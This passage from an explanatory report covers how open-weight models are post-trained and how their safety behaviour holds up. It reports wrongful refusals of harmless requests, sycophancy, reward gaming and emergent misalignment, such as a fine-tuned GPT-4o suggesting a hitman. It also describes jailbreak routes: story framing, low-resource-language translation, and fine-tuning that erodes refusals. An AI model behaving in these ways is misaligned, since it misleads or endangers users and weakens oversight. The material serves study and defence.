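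Meta checked Llama 2 for the same problem by scoring its answers with a second reward model trained on more varied public data. It saw no divergence between the two models' scores, and suspected that updating Llama 2 in repeated rounds had helped. Meta's own reward model may still have been biased toward Llama 2, whose lead over ChatGPT shrank when GPT-4 judged the answers instead. Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the comparisons that were not ties.

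### Training with a temporary instruction

Context distillation lets a developer train a model to behave as if it had read an instruction that is no longer there. Meta used it as a last step in Llama 2's safety training:

1. Put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt.
2. Have the model answer.
3. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model to give that answer to the bare prompt.

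More specific instructions worked better. If a user asked for a guide "proving" that the moon landing was fake, Meta could tell the model that the request involved misinformation and give it a template for a reply that corrects the claim, adds evidence and suggests other sources.

The method often made already good answers vaguer, with generic warnings that had little to do with the question. Meta therefore used it only on risky prompts, and kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

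For open weights, this is a better place for a safety instruction than the prompt, where whoever runs the model can simply delete it.

### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is awkward to run because the developer has to keep several large models in memory and generate new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

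The derivation starts from the penalised objective above, which has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible model gives answer *y* the probability

*q*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

In words, it takes the starting model's probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z* is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward:

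*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*q*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with *Z* cancels. Writing *π* for the model in training, which takes the place of *q*, gives the DPO loss:

*L* = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*g*(A) − *g*(B))))], where *g*(*y*) = log(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))

A is the preferred answer. The model's own change in probability now does the work of the reward.

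Suppose *β* is 0.1, and the starting model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38, so the worse answer, B, is more likely. Before training, both values of *g* are 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, A's log-probability has risen to −35 and B's has fallen to −48, so *g*(A) is 5 and *g*(B) is −10. Multiplying the difference of 15 by *β* gives 1.5, which results in the same probability of 0.82 and loss of 0.20 as in the reward-model example.

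A weakness of this loss is that it can be just as low when the model has become less likely to give the good answer. If A had fallen by 5 and B by 20, the difference would still be 15 and the loss still 0.20.

Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Meta added a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answer's probability from dropping. It removed the margin from the reward model's loss because the margin's benefit had faded as the data grew, but kept the reward model for rejection sampling. Annotators could also edit the better answer, which produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

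DPO also made preference training practical for small downstream developers. The clinic's firm could pair the model's visit notes with doctors' corrected versions and train on those pairs directly.

### A published recipe: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute publishes its post-training data as well as its methods. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the three stages of the institute's Tülu 3 recipe: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. Olmo 3 keeps the same order, but its data is very different from Meta's.

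| | Llama 2 (2023) | Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 27,540, written by annotators | 2.25 million, generated by other models |
| Comparisons | 1.4 million, judged by annotators | 200,000, with the stronger model's answer always preferred |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Two reward models trained on comparisons | Automatic checks and a language model as judge |

For the second row, the institute took one answer to each prompt from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. No person or model checked these labels. *Olmo 3* reports that more fine-tuning on the large model's answers alone made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between good and bad answers improved it.

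For reinforcement learning, the institute built on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1 point each, and the wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers, with an advantage of 0.75, more likely and the wrong ones, with −0.25, less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group. Chat has no correct answer to check against, so Qwen3 32B scores each reply between 0 and 1.

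The institute also dropped the KL penalty, a step it calls common practice, and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation. The algorithm still limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, but many small updates can add up to a large change. The finding fits a recipe in which a program can check the answers to about four fifths of the prompts, since a wrong answer can't pass such a check by sounding persuasive. It is weaker evidence about training on a learned reward model.

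Little of the training data in this recipe concerns safety. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the fine-tuning examples and 6% of the preference pairs, and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to the fine-tuning safety prompts. The reinforcement learning data had no safety category. Even so, the 32B model's safety score rose from 64.8 after fine-tuning to 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. When the institute extended the run to 2,300 steps, the score reached 83.6.

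No part of the recipe clearly explains that last jump. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which included safety prompts, and the judge may have rewarded good refusals. But the model's score on a test of general chat fell over the longer run, from 78.6 after DPO to 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 at the end.

### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, a method that uses the written policy directly in training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests, resist jailbreaks and rank conflicting instructions.

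OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 for its closed reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The developer gives the model a prompt together with the relevant part of the safety policy and asks it to reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developer keeps the ones that score well. The developer then removes the policy text from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer together. In a later round of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers.

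Deliberative alignment is context distillation with a much longer instruction. Llama 2 learned from answers generated with a safety instruction. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the reasoning, so it learns to recall the relevant rule and work out whether it applies, which should help with requests that no example covered. People write the policy but don't need to write or compare the answers.

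Releasing the weights changes who controls the highest-ranked instructions. The gpt-oss models learn to put the system message first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI can control the system message on its own servers, but when the clinic's firm runs gpt-oss, the firm writes that message itself, as does anyone who downloads the model to misuse it. The ranking protects the firm from users who try to override its instructions, but it offers no protection against misuse by the firm.

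### DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen

Chinese developers have moved towards rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though they are often only partly documented.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from conventional reward models, which output a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the company no longer uses them. For tasks that a program can't check, the model reasons through a rubric and then grades answers itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this takes only a minimal set of human annotations. The company trains separate specialist models this way, for example in mathematics or coding, and then trains one final model to match the output probabilities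 of more than ten of them.

Z.AI combines several kinds of reward, and *GLM-5* (2026) compares them. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Conventional reward models give steady scores but are easier to game with superficial patterns. Language models that reason about an answer are harder to game, but their scores vary more between attempts. Z.AI also found that training in stages weakens skills learned earlier, so Z.AI ends training with a round in which the model relearns them from its own previous versions.

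In describing these methods, neither Z.AI nor DeepSeek explains how its model learns to refuse harmful requests. Z.AI lists correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks as its general objectives. DeepSeek does not mention safety training in its description of its pipeline. Downstream developers will have to test the models to find out which requests they refuse.

Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3. Its staff wrote a starting set of prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model repeatedly rewrote these prompts into jailbreaks, for example by hiding the request in a story. K2 answered them, and a third model used a rubric to judge whether each attack had succeeded. For open-ended tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against several rubrics. Some rubrics described the values Moonshot wanted in an assistant,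 and others were meant to block tricks that earn reward without improving the answer.

### What is left for people to judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model instead of a human annotator to choose between answers. Anthropic popularized the approach in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which a model judged the harmlessness of answers against a list of written principles, while people still judged helpfulness.

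In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, AI feedback has replaced most human comparisons of answers and much of the human writing. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, reinforcement learning uses only the prompts from a well-known set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. An open reward model built on Qwen3 8B supplies every score in place of the human choices. The team had also tried a more varied set of prompts, but the reward model had trouble scoring the answers. The reward rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

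People still write the policies and rubrics, the starting prompts for safety training, and some example answers. Z.AI has experts write replies as examples of style, because models that learn only from generated text become wordy and formulaic. These jobs need far fewer people than Meta's weekly comparisons did, and each person's decisions affect much more of the training.

Generated preferences can also teach a model behavior that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B for sycophantic agreement, the habit of siding with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The preference data included 125,000 pairs in which the larger Qwen model's answer always counted as better, and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone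 produced less sycophancy than training on the Qwen pairs alone. The pairs were neutral with respect to sycophancy, so a person checking them for flattery would probably have found nothing to remove.

An AI judge has already been trained on somebody's feedback. When the Allen Institute chose Qwen3 32B to score Olmo's chat replies, it also adopted whatever standards for a good answer Alibaba had trained into that model.

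## Whose judgments does the feedback carry, and how much should a model refuse?

A foundation model's answers reflect the judgments of the people who wrote its policy and of the people or AI judge that rated its answers. People disagree widely about what is harmful or helpful, so different raters would have produced a somewhat different model. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests also tends to make it refuse more harmless ones, and someone has to decide how many harmless requests it is acceptable to refuse.

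These choices matter less in a single product. If the clinic's firm trains a model on doctors' corrections, the raters resemble the users. An upstream developer cannot match raters to users, because the same weights may be used in a clinic in Lisbon, a school in Lagos and a legal helpline in Jakarta.

### Disagreement among raters

Meta's guide warns developers that human feedback can polarise a model on subjective questions, and refers them to two older studies. Both concern the kind of work annotators do, though neither is about chatbots.

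In one of them, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their own beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. The higher a rater scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they tended to find those posts (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). A rater's race mattered less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters 3.59. More conservative raters also tended to give higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English, the dialect that C4's word list removed so often.

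The researchers then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post, a setup closer to how companies collect labels. Several of the same beliefs predicted the ratings, though fewer of the links were statistically reliable.

The developer's own instructions can also skew the data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions written by paid workers. The instructions included about eight sample questions on average, most of which followed a single pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it too. In one dataset, 36% of the samples and 59% of the collected questions began "What is the name". The pattern became much rarer when the team removed the samples from the instructions for two of the datasets. These workers were writing questions rather than judging answers, so the finding applies most directly to the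 prompts and example answers that annotators write for safety training. For example, annotators who see only samples about bombs will probably write too little about fraud.

### Asking a wider range of people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversies. For each opening message, participants saw answers from up to four models and scored them from 1 to 100.

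The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. One small Llama model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa.

Kirk's team then simulated a small group choosing a model for everyone. They sampled 100 people, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. When only American men chose, other Americans tended to get a model they liked less. When only white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the whole population was higher than with a representative group, but non-white people were worse off. The most popular model among Americans was the favourite of only 45% of those who saw it next to three others.

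PRISM's sample is skewed too. All the participants spoke English and worked for an online survey platform, and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. The models it used are old, and the researchers told them to keep answers to about 50 words.

Recruiting more varied raters does not solve the problem that language models' answers reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study for Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers that expressed different values. For example, someone grieving might want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one. Preferences varied widely within every country, while 21 language models answering in English leaned almost entirely towards secular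 values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. When four answers were sampled from a model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers representing "diverse values" raised that to 60%. Fine-tuning on the ordinary sets barely moved a model towards the intended values, while a model fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

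Meta used the second method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset much larger than PRISM. The table compares both with HH, an older dataset from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

### What happens to the model when the raters change

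*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants judged answers to prompts about gender, and disagreed about 85% of them. It then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time.

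Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. A GPT model with its own standard of toxicity assigned the scores, so a lower score does not prove that one group's judgment was better. Agreement within each group was also low, so a panel of women, for instance, would not give a developer a single women's view.

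How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24 points, majority voting by 16, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed by 4. Keeping every rating also gives the model more data, but averaging still lowered toxicity by 23 points with only one label per answer. Unlike a majority vote, which discards the minority's ratings, an average reflects them.

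A downstream developer can also retrain a model towards the values of one country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the pairs from each of five countries. On a separate measure of national culture, the retrained models came up to 27.7% closer to the target country than strong alternatives did. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the retrained models' answers more typical of national values. But the pairs were all in English, and they are based on a language model's predictions of what each respondent would want from an assistant.

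### Wrongful refusals

Meta's guide explains that a model that blocks more harmful requests will also block more harmless ones, and concludes that avoiding this trade-off is "probably impossible". It gives the example of the question "How does a Ponzi scheme operate?", which may come from a swindler or from someone who fears they are dealing with one.

When Meta increased the amount of safety data for Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues counted refusals on two sets of harmless prompts. On ordinary prompts, the refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, it rose from 15% to 27%.

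Newer models do well on early tests of over-refusal but not on later ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of mostly closed models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an early collection of harmless questions that sound unsafe. The same models refused 15 to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection.

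Some of these refusals come from filters around the model. On another hard test, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Published weights would not include that filter, so comparing the overall refusal rates of closed and open models can be misleading.

Biologists have particular reason to complain about refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk.

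Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model released in November. The company tested it on 1,500 human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm, with requests ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models compared, and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. The failure rate on harmless requests should be much lower in everyday use, because the test concentrates on sensitive subjects. The scoring for harmful requests is strict, and counts an answer as a failure even if the model left out the dangerous details.

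Beam's training involved the same trade-off as Llama 2's. Reinforcement learning made the safety-trained version 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. Reflection AI then trained the final model to combine that version's behaviour with the skills of a more capable one, which reversed about half of the gain and most of the loss.

A larger model eased the trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals. When Reflection AI increased the safety-trained version from 100 to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method the same, wrongful refusals fell by 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. Small open models, the ones the clinic's firm can afford to run, may therefore wrongly refuse more requests than large ones.

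### Counting the refusals

Suppose products built on one model receive a million requests a day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. If the model refuses harmful requests at Beam's rate and ordinary ones at Llama 2's rate of 0.05%, the day looks like this:

| | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 89 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 500 |

About 85% of the refused requests are harmless. If the wrongful-refusal rate were 1%, the model would refuse 9,999 harmless requests to stop the same 89 harmful ones.

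More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and *f* the share of harmless ones it refuses. Wrongful refusals outnumber correct ones whenever

*f*(1 − *h*) > *sh*

With the rates in the table, this happens when fewer than about one request in 1,800 is harmful.

The counts alone do not show that the model refuses too much. Wrongly refusing a recipe wastes a minute of someone's time, while one set of working instructions for a nerve agent could kill many people. But with open weights, some of the 89 people can retrain the model to answer and ask again. The other 500 mostly won't retrain it, so they bear more of the burden of refusals than the counts suggest.

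### Languages with little training data

Safety training works best in languages with plenty of training text. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into languages with little such text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LSR* (2026) cites another early finding that human feedback training cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but only 20% in those with little.

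This gap has largely disappeared in the leading closed models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes how one of the early tests was repeated on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, in ten languages including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in languages with little data were within 1% of those in languages with plenty.

The evidence on small open models is weaker. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages, and found a remaining gap, far smaller than the one from 2023. The model gave harmful answers to 24% of one group of requests in Yoruba, but that figure is based on six answers that software labelled and no Yoruba speaker checked. Improvements in newer models do not help people who still use old weights like these.

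A model may recognise a harmful request in a low-resource language and still answer it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models' internal activity often separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in these languages without triggering a refusal. Steering that activity improved refusals, but anyone running an open model would have to do this themselves.

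### The censorship objection

The training that teaches a model to refuse bomb recipes can also teach it to refuse questions about history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that better alignment methods therefore give governments and companies better tools for censorship and manipulation. They accept that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places. They call a restriction misuse when it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it.

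Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promote the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. China's internet regulator reportedly requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the party. Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, which promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa after changes, apparently to its system prompt.

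Some of these controls do not come with published weights. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because of an output filter. Refusals learned in post-training do come with the weights, so a school that builds a history tutor on a model with these refusals could unknowingly pass them on to its pupils.

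Ball and Hackemann note that filtering the pretraining data affects a model more deeply than such refusals do. A censor could filter out text about a massacre, but the effect would be less durable than that of filtering out text about bioweapons, because text about the massacre is easy to find outside the censor's reach.

Critics of the argument reply that governments have other ways to censor AI, and that China already keeps Western models out. They also point to courts and to laws such as the EU's AI Act. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries have no comparable law, and that free-speech law in the United States might even protect a company that slants its own model.

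Some libertarians would end alignment research altogether. They compare a chatbot to a word processor, which nobody expects to check documents for harmful content, and see jailbreaks as a way around repression. Ball and Hackemann reject this, citing reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment. They propose disclosure of alignment data and policies, standard tests for political suppression, and competition between models.

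Their evidence shows that the same methods serve both purposes. It does not show that research on safety refusals has caused more censorship, since the governments involved controlled the press and the internet long before that research began. The case for disclosure holds either way, because builders can use a model's refusal data to see which refusals concern weapons and which concern politics.

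### How much alignment to ship

An upstream developer can publish a model that refuses a wide range of requests, or one that refuses little and leaves the policy to whoever builds on it. Meta's guide gives product builders much of this choice. It tells them to write a content policy for their own audience and region, and to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

The case for a lightly aligned release is that the builder, unlike the upstream developer, knows the users. A clinic needs frank answers about overdoses, while a homework app for children may not. The PRISM results suggest that no single set of preferences will suit most people, and PLURAL shows that a builder can shift a model's values with ordinary fine-tuning. Broad refusals also give a few companies influence over what people in many countries can ask.

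However, many builders will not change the model's behaviour. A small firm may have no annotators, no written policy and no way to test the model in Yoruba, so its users get the model as released. A lightly aligned model also helps a careless or malicious user immediately, whereas a strongly aligned one requires them to first find a jailbreak, retrain it or download an altered copy. A builder who finds the model too strict can loosen it by fine-tuning, though that takes work and may weaken refusals the builder wanted to keep.

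The choice need not be the same for every subject. Few legitimate products need a model that helps people make biological weapons, so an upstream developer can refuse that for everyone without hindering many of them, provided the refusals don't spread to ordinary biology. Religion, politics and tone are better left to the builder, because reasonable people disagree about them and a mistake does less damage. Medicine and computer security are harder, since the same answer can help a professional and an attacker.

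Developers do not always separate these subjects. Reflection AI's list of 15 harms includes biological weapons, but also pornography "inappropriate for a general-purpose assistant" and the recitation of copyrighted text. A publisher of adult fiction and a primary school starting from the same weights would want opposite rules on pornography.

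## Does alignment survive when others fine-tune the model?

Alignment often survives fine-tuning only in part. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with many more harmful requests, depending on the data and the model. Fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field, such as wrong medical advice, can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Developers can reduce both problems, but no known method prevents them reliably.

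Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less data and effort than the original safety training took. The clinic's firm doesn't want to remove them, but its fine-tuning may weaken them anyway. Tse and colleagues class this unintended loss as an accident risk of open weights, separate from misuse.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets that many developers used to make models more helpful. They trained for one pass through each dataset, with the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

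| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of alignment worse. In both models, refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a developer who tested only a few subjects could miss the problem.

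The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. They made most of these with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets and was repeated three times with different random seeds. They counted a run as weakening refusals if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

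| Model | Complied before | LoRA runs that weakened refusals (of 15) | Complied after those runs | Complied after the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18–24% | 1.7–15% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 | 12–48% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13–36% | 0.7–11% |
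| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

How much fine-tuning raised compliance depended mostly on the type of data. Alpaca and Dolly each raised it by a median of 22 points in the seven main models, and a set of programming instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights raised compliance more than LoRA did. With the three instruction datasets, it brought Llama 3.1 8B's compliance to between 54% and 84%.

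The medical result is encouraging for the clinic's firm, but not conclusive. Turning dictation into notes is closer to summarising than to answering exam questions, and in an earlier experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that previous studies may have underestimated the risk of narrow tasks because they used models with strong safety training and cautious learning rates. Results also vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26.

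These experiments tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, which answered in English without writing out their reasoning. Other language models judged the answers. Two judges from different model families agreed on 98.7% of the answers after LoRA training, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such large changes.

### Why harmless training has this effect

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Given the same requests, the base model, which has had no safety training, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time on its own, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can learn from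 ordinary text that people who open this way rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

The team also compared the probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. If a harmful answer had already begun, the chat model often continued it. Fine-tuning on new data also changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most, so it can easily disrupt refusals, which depend on those tokens.

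The researchers also trained the chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in the model's own answers to ordinary requests to preserve its general behaviour. The retrained model lost less safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

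A broader explanation is that safety training only slightly changes a model whose knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises findings that safety behaviour seems to depend on a small share of the weights and that models show "elasticity", a tendency to return towards their pretrained behaviour when training resumes. This fits the results of *Deep Ignorance*, in which further training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but did not give the model knowledge it had never learned. But this explanation alone does not predict that fine-tuning on Alpaca will weaken refusals while fine-tuning on medical exam questions will leave them mostly intact.

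Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised forgetting as another possible explanation for the lost safety in 2023. A network that learns new material can lose some of what it learned before, which might include the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. *DataShield* (2026) also found that models could still tell the two apart after harmless fine-tuning, and attributes the lost safety to a greater tendency to comply.

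The classifier's readings did change at the last token before the answer begins. In the versions with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that token fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. The readings for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and had moved furthest for the requests the model complied with. This supports the view that fine-tuning affects the start of the answer more than how the model processes the request.

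Cao and colleagues report a correlation and make no claim about cause. A classifier shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The classifier was also less accurate on requests from other collections, where its readings at the end of the request did weaken somewhat. The test covers only one kind of forgetting, since a model could still recognise a harmful request but be less likely to refuse it.

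### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that made it known in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

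The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1, once fine-tuned, was about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. The researchers suspect that the model picks up the intention implied by the examples, in this case to harm the user covertly.

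The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the problem.

The 20% figure overstates how common the behaviour was, because the team had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, and compared versions trained on insecure and secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. Llama 3.1 70B and two base models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, did so in one. Larger models were more susceptible, so the largest open-weight models would be the most exposed, though few downstream developers can afford to fine-tune them.

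Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. Betley and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment rates of up to 40% in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% for medicine and sports and 35% for finance on prompts outside the training subject. By contrast, a 2025 study of open models cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found rates well under 1%.

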